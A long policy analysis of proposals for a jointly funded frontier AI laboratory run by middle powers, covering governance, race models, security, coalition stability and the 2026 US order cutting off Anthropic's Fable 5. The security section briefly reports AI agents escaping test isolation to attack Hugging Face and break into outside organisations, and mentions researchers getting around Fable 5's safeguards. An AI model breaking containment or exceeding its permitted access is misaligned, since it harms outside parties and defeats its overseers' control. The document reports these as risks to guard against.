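Abecassis and colleagues want fewer core sites than members, because researchers do better work when enough good colleagues are nearby. Petropoulos and colleagues would keep sensitive work at the central hub and let universities and institutes elsewhere do much of the rest. Leicht expects the company to spread across several cities because recruits will not all want to live in the same place and depending on a single country would be risky.

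Researchers and chips do not have to be in the same place. Researchers in Paris can use a data centre in northern Sweden, so a country with cheap electricity can host machines without breaking up the research team. This makes an AI laboratory easier to divide among countries than an aircraft factory. Splitting the team that trains the main model would be much riskier, as Airbus's problems with dividing work on the A380's wiring suggest.

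Ministers will still ask what their country gets for its money. Tan and colleagues reject permanent national quotas and want each partner's role to change as its abilities do. Their plan to have countries adapt the model for their own use would also help satisfy ministers. For example, Spanish engineers are probably the best people to adapt a model for Spanish schools, so giving them the work costs the consortium little, while ESA's geographic-return rule can be more expensive.

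For chips and buildings, the laboratory could copy CERN and let a firm from an under-represented country match a slightly lower bid. But few members have firms that could supply the chips, so most of the hardware money would go to firms outside the consortium under any rule.

### Who owns the results

A member such as Mistral would bring code and data it already owns. In joint research, partners usually keep ownership of what they bring and license it to the project, while a contract settles who owns the new results. Abecassis and colleagues likewise want an agreement that protects existing property and shares what the partners develop together. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a less detailed proposal, suggests paying companies for their technology and staff with a share of revenue and long-term purchase contracts.

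Patents would matter less than in most industries, because the leading AI developers rely on trade secrets. A patent requires the inventor to publish a method but lets them stop others from using it for a time. Trade secrets lose their protection once others legitimately learn them, and researchers take much of what they know to their next job. Leicht wants to recruit researchers from American laboratories partly for this knowledge, a practice he calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". American companies could do the same to the consortium. Members would therefore have to choose between sharing methods widely, which makes leaks more likely, and restricting them to a few staff, which gives the countries that paid for the research less access to it.

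Abecassis and colleagues let the founders choose whether to release finished models openly, license them, offer them through a central service or combine these approaches. Petropoulos and colleagues would have the laboratory begin with open weights, then license more dangerous models to approved companies, and eventually run the most dangerous ones itself. The laboratory would earn nothing directly from open weights, while approved companies would pay for a licence by funding research programmes. A central service could bring in the most money, but the laboratory would need a product team to run it.

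### Who gets access and at what price

Two proposals involve selling different levels of access. Petropoulos and colleagues would give full members votes and access to the most sensitive work, while partial members would pay much less and use only the less sensitive research and services. Leicht would let other countries buy guaranteed access one level below the main coalition's, without full voting rights. He would also consider giving exclusive access to companies that invest. That might bring in money, but it would weaken the public-good argument for the lab, since taxpayers in every member state would be helping those companies get ahead of their competitors.

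Tan and colleagues suggest that countries could run their national entities as public utilities, like water or electricity companies, although they leave the decision to each country. In exchange for cheap public power, faster building permits or access to public data, the entity would have to offer everyone an affordable service, publish its costs and accept audits. A regulator would limit its income:

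allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × value of assets)

Suppose a national entity owns €3 billion of computers, spends €500 million a year on running costs and is allowed to earn 6 per cent a year on its assets. Tan and colleagues suggest writing off the equipment over two or three years, because models date so quickly. Over three years, depreciation is €1 billion a year, and the allowed revenue in the first year is €1.68 billion. An electricity company with the same assets, running costs and rate of return, but a thirty-year write-off, could collect only €780 million from its customers that year, less than half as much.

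Tan and colleagues justify this model by calling AI a natural monopoly, a market that one large supplier can serve more cheaply than several. But they also write that language models are becoming a commodity. Water customers can't switch suppliers, whereas users of an AI service could turn to an American company or download an open model. The entity might then be unable to collect the revenue its regulator allowed, and taxpayers would have to cover the difference. Utilities that earn a return on their assets also have an incentive to buy more equipment than they need. This kind of regulation would suit a shared data centre with long contracts better than a chatbot.

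National adaptation would also be a recurring expense. If the joint company released a new base model every six months, each entity would have to adapt and test it again. Large countries could afford this, but small ones such as Estonia or Luxembourg might prefer to share a team with their neighbours. The consortium could also do most of the later training centrally and leave members only the work on language, law and local data.

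### How to prevent a foreign takeover

A foreign company cannot buy a treaty body or an EDIC, so either form would protect EFAI's planned laboratory from a foreign takeover. Leicht's company would be easier to buy into, because he would let governments sell some of their shares after it succeeded. He would limit private ownership to a level the governments considered strategically safe. The members could also agree in advance that any government selling its shares must offer them to the others first.

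The private partners are easier takeover targets. If an American company bought Mistral after Mistral joined the Public AI Company, the buyer would also gain a place in the consortium and access to its models. The founding contract could end both as soon as Mistral was sold, but Mistral's engineers would keep what they had already learned. Start-ups that grow out of the research would need similar terms, since foreign investors may well offer them the most money.

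A competitor may be able to hire away the laboratory's staff without buying the laboratory. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid to license its models without acquiring the company. Public ownership would not have prevented this. Good pay, interesting work and contracts that reward people for staying would probably protect the laboratory better than a ban on selling its shares.

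Member countries could also pass technology to outsiders. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the consortium suspend the votes of a country that did so, restrict its access or, in serious cases, expel it.

### Speed and accountability

Leicht makes the strongest case for speed, arguing that today's leading developers have the only structure known to produce frontier models and that a project this expensive should not try out another. Delay also costs money. The smaller of the two budgets includes €13 billion of chips, and if they last four years, they lose almost €9 million of value a day, even while a committee is deciding how to use them. The three-month review that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would be quick for a university, but leading developers might release a new model in that time.

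The case for accountability is that the public would bear most of the losses. Unlike founders who have to keep convincing private investors, founders with four years of guaranteed public money could pursue a bad idea for a long time. The Human Brain Project's leadership changed course only after hundreds of scientists publicly revolted. A few unelected people might also end up controlling a very powerful system. Forethought tentatively favours an international project, but lists concentrated power, bureaucracy and poor decisions among its main worries.

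The two aims conflict less if governments keep to a short list of decisions. Petropoulos and colleagues observe that many public bodies do the opposite. Auditors can trace a small project's spending in detail, but nobody has to explain why the larger programme began. Governments could reserve the power to choose the director, set the multi-year budget, admit members, approve the release of major models and close the laboratory. They could make most of these decisions in a few meetings a year and leave everything else to the director. The aims would still conflict over the release of a powerful model, because governments would most want time to consider it when competitors were least likely to wait.

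None of the proposals can show whether a minister would respect such a list after the director had closed a site in the minister's region, or whether a first-rate researcher would take a job that answers to ten governments. Petropoulos and colleagues take as models ARIA and its German counterpart SPRIND, which gained similar freedoms in December 2023, but they acknowledge that both agencies are too young to judge by their results. Each agency also answers to a single government, so the two provide little evidence so far about a lab shared by several.

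Before governments sign an agreement, officials from the likely members could spend a few days applying each set of rules to invented cases, such as a director who wants to end a national programme or a member that overvalues its old computers. They would probably behave better than they would with real money at stake, but they would learn which rules cause deadlock even among people who are trying to agree.

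## Whether a joint lab would make AI development safer

Even a well-governed joint lab could make AI more dangerous if it gave existing developers another competitor to race against. Supporters who expect it to make AI safer rely on three separate claims: that merging rivals reduces the pressure to cut corners, that a public body has better incentives than a company, and that everyone benefits from pooled safety research. One of these claims could hold for a consortium of middle powers even if another did not.

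### From a research centre to a world monopoly

The main safety proposals differ most in what would happen to existing developers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) would leave them in place. The paper describes an AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN and ITER, with its own compute and engineers. Leading companies would give its researchers access to their models to study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. A separate Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would buy or develop advanced models for countries that the market serves poorly. It could also offer access as a reward to countries that accept stricter AI rules. Five of the paper's eleven contributors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They probably knew what such companies would accept, but also had a reason not to propose replacing those companies.

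*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes gradually absorbing existing developers into a partnership of allies and companies. The American government would lead it much as it leads the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that pay more get better access. The partnership would begin with one pilot training run, grow if that went well, and later take in the remaining private and national projects.

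Miles Brundage, who helped write the proposal by Ho and colleagues and has since left OpenAI, wants a civilian "CERN for AI". He proposes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that its members first secure their chips and data centres, then agree on safety methods, and only then work together to build more capable AI. He hopes every country will eventually join, including China, but Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

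*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the most far-reaching proposal, that a joint lab be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of compute. It suggests a limit of 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. The paper does not discuss how to get governments to agree to the ban.

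Forethought also favours a monopoly. In its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill says that most of the benefit would come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to slide into dictatorship. He describes the note as closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers the satellite consortium to CERN or the Manhattan Project as a model, because people would probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. However, Intelsat's satellites could not cause a catastrophe, so its record is better evidence about sharing ownership than about safety.

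### Why fewer teams can mean more caution

The usual argument for merging rivals comes from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

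Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the cost:

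s = μ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if the result is above 1

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness. The table gives the risk of disaster at three levels of knowledge, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 3 and *e* = 1.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know every capability |
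|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 48% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

In the simplest case, three teams all take full precautions. Adding a fourth team raises the risk to 25 per cent, and merging two of the four would bring it back to zero. Knowing how far along rivals are increases the risk, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead.

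Adding a team does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, *μ* is 4 and *e* is 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

### What a middle-power laboratory would do to the race

A consortium that started a frontier laboratory would add another developer alongside the American and Chinese companies. Even if it brought in Mistral and Cohere, it would not reduce the number of developers close to the lead.

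An extra team's effect on safety depends on how capable it is. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8. If a joint laboratory moved into second place and cut the lead to 0.3, the leader would choose 0.3. A laboratory in fifth place would not change the leader's choice, so the cheaper follower strategy would also add less pressure to the race.

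A joint laboratory might also reduce enmity. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could make falling behind less serious for any one power. In the simplest version of the model, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.75 would fully offset the effect of a fourth team. But the US or Chinese government might see the new laboratory as a threat, which would raise *e*.

Brundage and Belfield want to bring the leading developers into one project. With a long lead, the project could spend more time on safety, and a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring precautions. Brundage accepts that capable developers outside the project would limit how long it could slow down.

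*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a newer model that supports part of this reasoning. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory harms all of them, but each counts only its own share of the danger. The period modeled runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule on how much compute they devote to making AI more capable. Each laboratory races harder when there are more competitors. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

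By this reasoning, a cautious joint laboratory would achieve little while others kept racing. A rule binding every developer could slow them down without a merger. The voluntary accord that six American AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

Gan's numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. He set the strength of competition so that the laboratories in his model would race, and he took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's worked example. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model produces the racing speed he assumed.

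Armstrong and colleagues simplify even further, assuming that the race has one finishing line, every team draws its capability from the same range, and precautions always slow a team down. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster would hurt every firm equally. A company that expected others to bear most of the damage would be less careful than the model predicts. However, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race over many rounds in which customers may find out about unsafe teams and abandon them, which gives even a selfish company a reason to be careful.

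The race model also assumes that laboratories can merge instantly and without difficulty. Airbus had wiring trouble five years after its partners merged, which suggests that integration can be slow and difficult. A merged AI laboratory might be slower without being safer, and it could lose its lead while its members argued.

### Whether a public owner would be more careful

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but considers a national project the most secure and a private one the most feasible. He argues that companies have to satisfy shareholders and release products before their money runs out, and that they would not bear all the harm their work might cause. Allied governments would also have to explain their plans to one another, so a single leader would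 find it harder to make a reckless decision in secret.

The rankings are Belfield's judgement, and he does not compare the accident records of public and private developers. Governments also have reasons to hurry, such as prestige and military advantage. A minister who has promised voters a European frontier model may dislike a six-month delay as much as an investor would.

A government that owns a laboratory also has to regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that it was too lenient. A joint laboratory would need an inspector independent of the ministers who had staked their reputations on the laboratory.

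The laboratory's source of income may matter more than who owns it. The Public AI Company that Tan and colleagues propose would sell services and repay launch aid from its sales, which would reward it for releasing models early. Belfield would let private partners profit from frontier AI to secure their willing cooperation, which would preserve some of the commercial pressure he criticises. A grant-funded institute with no customers would have less reason to rush, so the claim that a joint laboratory would have better incentives is most convincing for one that sells nothing.

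### Safety research that others can use

Ho and colleagues note that companies may spend too little on safety research, since their competitors would share the benefit.

Publicly funded research could help even if no teams merged, as a small change to the race model shows. Suppose new methods halve the speed that teams lose by taking precautions. Skipping precautions then gains them half as much, so they choose twice the level of safety, up to the maximum of 1. With five teams that know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, the risk falls from 40 per cent to zero. An institute could publish such methods without building a frontier model or adding a team to the race. The result depends on every developer adopting them.

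Access to models is the main practical difficulty. Companies may refuse to admit outside researchers, who might copy a model's weights, imitate the model by collecting its answers, or work out how the company built it. Ho and colleagues point out that some work needs less access. Researchers can design safety tests by sending a model questions. To study its internal workings they need the weights, but they can often use an older model, which the company has less reason to guard.

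A new institute could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most dangerous systems. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers hold posts at both. Brundage proposes that rival companies test one another's models, since some of the best experts on any model's weaknesses work for a competitor. A public institute could host these tests as a neutral party.

Some safety results would be dangerous to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues want to build AI from smaller components that people can understand more easily, but a method that gets the same performance from a smaller model might also make the largest models much more powerful. They propose checking such results before sharing them, even with member countries.

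Pooled safety research is still the most promising of the three for middle powers. It does not require them to catch up with OpenAI, and it would help even if the United States and China never joined.

### Power, dangerous knowledge and competing ideas

A world monopoly would end the race by removing the competitors who might otherwise keep the winner in check. Brundage admits that a badly designed project could concentrate power even more than competition does. He proposes keeping the most capable AI in one place but spreading control over it. The public would help set the rules for its behaviour, riskier decisions would need wider approval, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them.

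Technical controls could support these rules. Belfield describes chips, still in development, that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, which would give each of them a veto. The members would also need a veto over how the laboratory used a finished model, since a leader could use an existing model without starting another training run.

MacAskill defends a monopoly on the grounds that one country might otherwise develop AGI alone and become a dictatorship. This argument works only if the other members could stop the leading country. In Belfield's partnership, the United States would probably consult its allies but make the final decisions itself, and it would keep the data centres on its own territory. Allies that objected could leave and withdraw their money, but the United States would still have the model.

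A laboratory run by middle powers would reduce the concentration of power by giving more countries advanced AI, but it would also add a competitor, which could make an accident more likely. Governments that worry mainly about American or Chinese dominance may accept that risk, but those that worry mainly about an accident probably should not.

Sharing a model among members also spreads knowledge that could help people design weapons or attack computer networks. Ho and colleagues would consider excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admitting only those that accept common rules. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban on outside development but only a few join the most advanced research. Either approach would limit leaks, but the second asks some governments to support a project whose most important work they cannot see.

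Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central facility. If a single laboratory chose a flawed method, few people outside it would have the compute to find the mistake. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although a network would be harder to secure. It would keep some of the benefits of competition if the laboratories shared funding and safety rules and had no reason to beat one another to market.

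### Open research and guarded weights

The founders of the European Future AI Initiative want open science. Publishing a model lets outsiders find its faults, but a published model cannot be recalled, and users can retrain a harmless model to do harmful things. A laboratory that reached the frontier therefore could not safely promise in advance to publish everything.

Gan makes an unusual argument for openness. If every laboratory published its findings on AI capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace the common rule sets. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases the danger, but the two results are compatible because the teams in their model learn only how strong their rivals are, while Gan's laboratories also get their rivals' methods. Gan accepts that real laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals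 can read what they publish.

Brundage would guard the weights but make the project fairly open, so that outsiders would know the safety plan, who can change the AI's behaviour and what went wrong in any security incident. Users around the world could send questions to the most capable model, perhaps up to a limit. They would have freer access to weaker versions, some of which would run in secure data centres abroad. The laboratory might publish the weights of others. Before releasing any version more widely, it would have to test it, including by trying to retrain it for harmful uses.

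RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, at which a developer can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A developer needs the fourth or fifth to resist a determined foreign government. At government sites with comparable protection, vetting can cover employees' finances, private lives and foreign relatives. Staff may need permission to travel to conferences, and often work in small, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects such rules to make recruitment harder and research slower.

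Vetting staff would be harder at a laboratory with many nationalities. A French security agency may know little about a researcher from Brazil or Japan, so the members would have to trust one another's checks, as NATO allies already do for some military secrets. The members would also have to agree on whom to exclude, and a ban on people with close family in China would rule out many good researchers. Citizenship is an unreliable guide to loyalty. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship, but several of the other spies were American.

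Brundage suggests dividing the technical secrets among teams, so that one spy or departing employee could reveal only part of them. This would also make it harder for members to check what the laboratory was doing. A small inspection team from several countries, with access to everything, could reassure them, though each inspector could also leak secrets. Too much secrecy can also be dangerous. Belfield notes that it contributed to American fears of a "missile gap" during the Cold War, which encouraged an arms race.

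Security at AI laboratories now also includes containing the AI itself. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to isolate them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training. A joint laboratory would have to cut its experimental systems off from the internet and monitor what large groups of agents did together. If it used supercomputers in several countries, every site would need the same protection.

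A joint lab would also need a way to stop quickly. Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, proposes that MAGIC maintain an emergency system to detect dangers, alert the responsible officials and halt training or withdraw a model. MAGIC would hold regular drills to see how long this takes. In a lab with ten member governments, the manager on duty would need the authority to stop a training run without waiting for a vote. Restarting it could require the members' approval.

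## Whether a coalition could form, hold and move in time

Governments would have to fund a joint laboratory for years before knowing whether it worked, and any of them might be tempted to leave during that time. A simple game with invented numbers shows when that temptation is strong and which rules reduce it.

### When leaving pays

Suppose a laboratory costs 300 and is worth 100 to each of five states. If each pays 60, each gains 40. If the shares are fixed and one state refuses to pay, the others have only 240, so they take their money back and the project ends. The state that refused loses its own gain of 40, so no state benefits from leaving.

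But the other four might prefer to save the project, since they could pay 75 each and still gain 25. If the state that left can still use the models, it pays nothing and gains 100 instead of 40. Only one state can do this, because if another left too, the remaining three would have to pay 100 each and gain nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to leave before the others do.

An outsider might also offer a member more to leave. Staying is worth 40, so an offer above 40 is enough, even if the member loses access to the models. With fixed shares, one such departure ends the project, and the other four states lose a total of 160. The coalition is harder to break if its members will cover a gap and cut off anyone who leaves. An outsider would then have to offer one state more than 40 and another more than 25, since each remaining member would be paying 75 after the first left.

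The table shows what a member can still gain under different rules, leaving aside money it has already spent.

| Rules | By staying | By leaving | Outside offer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares, nobody covers a gap | 40 | 0 | More than 40 |
| Others cover the gap, leaver keeps access | 40 | 100 | None |
| Others cover the gap, leaver loses access | 40 | 0 | More than 40 |
| The same, with half paid in advance | 70 | 0 | More than 70 |
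| The same, with everything paid in advance | 100 | 0 | More than 100 |

Advance payment helps because a member cannot get the money back by leaving. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, in a form that nobody can withdraw. Requiring members to forfeit their shares in the laboratory if they leave has a similar effect. Suppose that 20 of the 100 comes from a member's shares. A member that had paid half its contribution and could keep its shares would give up only 50 by leaving, so an offer of 51 would be enough to draw it away. If it had to forfeit the shares, the offer would have to exceed 70.

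Limiting access to those who pay removes the biggest reward for leaving, but the laboratory cannot limit access if it publishes its weights. Even with closed weights, a former member could keep running any model it already had. It would lose only the later versions, and that loss matters more the faster models go out of date.

Strict commitments also put states off joining. Suppose a successful laboratory would be worth 100 to a state. If the state must pay 60 at once, it should join only if it thinks the chance of success is better than 60 per cent. If it could pay 30 now and the other 30 only after a reliable test had shown that the laboratory worked, a chance of 43 per cent would be enough. Commitments can also keep a bad project going. Britain's new government wanted to cancel Concorde in 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause.

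Past consortia have lost members. When Britain left Airbus, West Germany covered much of the gap. France abandoned Unidata for a merger with an American-controlled company. No AI consortium has yet faced such a test. Leicht predicts that Washington would approach members one at a time, offering large data centres and exemptions from export controls, and he doubts that Britain would refuse. He would rather start without half-committed states than lose them later.

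Washington already has programmes through which it could make such offers. In August 2026 the State Department launched one to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). There is no sign that the department designed the programme to break up a consortium.

### The American order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for selected organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The order covered those inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).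 The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Its older models remained available.

Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department sent the order in a private letter, requiring Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreigner access. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders* points out that earlier American controls had covered chips and the tools for making them, not access to AI itself.

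Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to provide staff to help test them. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

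Allied governments protested and asked for exceptions. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for less dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

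At the G7 summit that week, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The summit ended without an agreement, and Washington refused a request for a bilateral exemption, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

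The order strengthens the case for a joint laboratory because a contract with Anthropic could not have protected foreign customers from losing access, since the company had to obey its government. But the cut-off lasted only 18 days, and users could fall back on older models. Suppose the EU, Canada and Australia expected one such cut-off every year, and their own laboratory could fully replace the missing model. The smaller of the two proposed laboratories, at almost $12 billion a year, would pay for itself as insurance only if the cut-off cost them about $650 million a day. That is nearly 1 per cent of their daily economic output, and losing Fable 5 probably cost far less. If a cut-off lasted all year, a loss of 0.05 per cent of output would justify the same laboratory.

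The order also shows how quickly the United States could put pressure on a consortium. The order required no new law, only a letter based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. If a laboratory used American chips, cloud services or AI agents, the United States could restrict it in the same way through its suppliers.

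Britain's experience later in the year suggests what a close ally could lose by joining. Its AI Security Institute had often tested American models before their release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which relayed a report by Politico. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. By 11 October Washington had dropped the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The American rules for new models were still unpublished, and Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether they prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Nobody has reported a threat to withdraw such access from countries that join a rival project, but a British minister would have to consider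 the possibility.

### Chips and the limits of ASML's leverage

Nvidia and AMD are both American companies that rely on Taiwan's TSMC to manufacture their best chips. A consortium that bought from AMD as well as Nvidia might get better prices and shorter waits, but it would be no safer from American export controls or a conflict over Taiwan.

The United States has used these controls before. In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. A rule it issued in January 2025 would have limited exports to most countries but exempted 18 close allies. Five of the seven states that later founded the European Future AI Initiative were exempt, but Poland and Luxembourg were not. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. If it had stayed in force, some members of the initiative could have bought chips freely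 while others would have needed permission or had to stay within limits.

The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give its AI gigafactories "seamless access to necessary hardware", according to IBTimes UK's *EU Opens Bids for Seven AI Super-Hubs*. Such letters can help buyers plan and may improve their place in the queue, but they usually do not oblige a company to deliver. None of the three companies could ship chips if the United States banned the exports.

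Europe's strongest source of leverage is ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips. Leicht suggests that if the American government stopped chip sales to the laboratory, the coalition should withhold these machines, along with raw materials, and memory chips too if East Asian countries had joined. He hopes that Nvidia, which needs those supplies and wants more customers, would then persuade the government to back down.

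The threat to withhold ASML's machines has serious weaknesses. Most of them go to TSMC and other Asian manufacturers, so withholding them would hurt Taiwan before it hurt the United States, and could delay the consortium's own chips. Factories could keep using their existing machines, at least until they needed parts or servicing. ASML also depends on American components, including light sources made in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against it. American objections have helped keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019.

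Leicht himself calls the plan highly risky. It assumes that Americans would not take the laboratory seriously enough to endanger their own chip supply over it, so the protection would weaken as the laboratory began to succeed. A coalition that used its leverage from ASML to protect its chip supply would also find it harder to use that leverage to negotiate access to American models.

Buying chips early would be a simpler precaution. Unlike access to Fable 5, which ended within hours, chips in a European data centre would keep working after an export ban. The laboratory could go on training models for several years, but could not expand its computing capacity or replace worn-out equipment.

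### Whether researchers and companies would come

Nobody has tried to recruit a full team for such a laboratory, so the claims about staff are mostly guesses. Leicht proposes relying on about seven founders to recruit the rest. He would guarantee the founders a total of $2.5 billion, or more than $350 million each, because they might be giving up shares of similar value. Few ministers could easily defend such payments in parliament, but a laboratory without well-known leaders would find it harder to attract other staff.

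A new laboratory may soon learn less about the leading companies' methods by hiring their staff, because the companies increasingly limit what each team knows and leave more of the work to AI agents. The laboratory would need agents too, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for developing competing ones.

The June order may have made some foreign researchers at American companies more willing to leave, since it cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from the models they had worked on. There is no evidence yet that any have left because of it. If Britain stayed out, the coalition would also lack one of Europe's largest groups of experienced researchers, because Google DeepMind is based in London. The coalition could open an office there, but that would create jobs in a country that was not paying.

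European researchers disagree about whether existing companies would be much help. The Science Media Center published statements from several of them after the June order. One of them, Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Leicht would absorb teams from Mistral and Cohere but not their management or brands, because he thinks the best researchers see the two companies as failed competitors. The people who run those companies would have little reason to agree to this plan.

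Mistral and Cohere could also benefit without merging. If the laboratory published its weights, the companies could build products on them for free, like the state in the game that leaves but keeps access. If the laboratory sold its own services, they would face a subsidised competitor. They might join to avoid that, but their owners would ask for a high price.

So far the companies have grown separately or bought one another. Mistral borrowed money for its own data centre, and Cohere bought Aleph Alpha. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other groups pledged in December 2026 to work on projects to speed up AI development in Europe. That is far from a merger. Governments would probably find it easier to hire companies for particular tasks, or let them sell the laboratory's models, than to combine them.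 Keeping the companies separate would also preserve some choice. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues in another Science Media Center statement that Europe needs several providers of its own.

### How long the laboratory would take

The consortia that advocates want to imitate took years to produce a first result. OpenEuroLLM was faster, but it built a much smaller product, and its time in the table runs from the start of the project, not the original proposal.

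| Project | Start | First result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Proposal, December 1949 | First accelerator, August 1957 | 7 years 8 months |
| Airbus | British proposal, February 1965 | A300 in service, May 1974 | 9 years 3 months |
| EuroHPC | Commission proposal, January 2018 | First new supercomputer, April 2021 | 3 years 3 months |
| OpenEuroLLM | Start of project, February 2025 | Prelude, December 2026 | 1 year 10 months |

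AI advances much faster than this. METR measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), its report, found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months, as did Britain's AI Security Institute using a stricter version of the measure. At that slower rate, the length would grow roughly 45-fold in the 22 months that OpenEuroLLM needed for its first model. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the trend may not last and METR warns that its current tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

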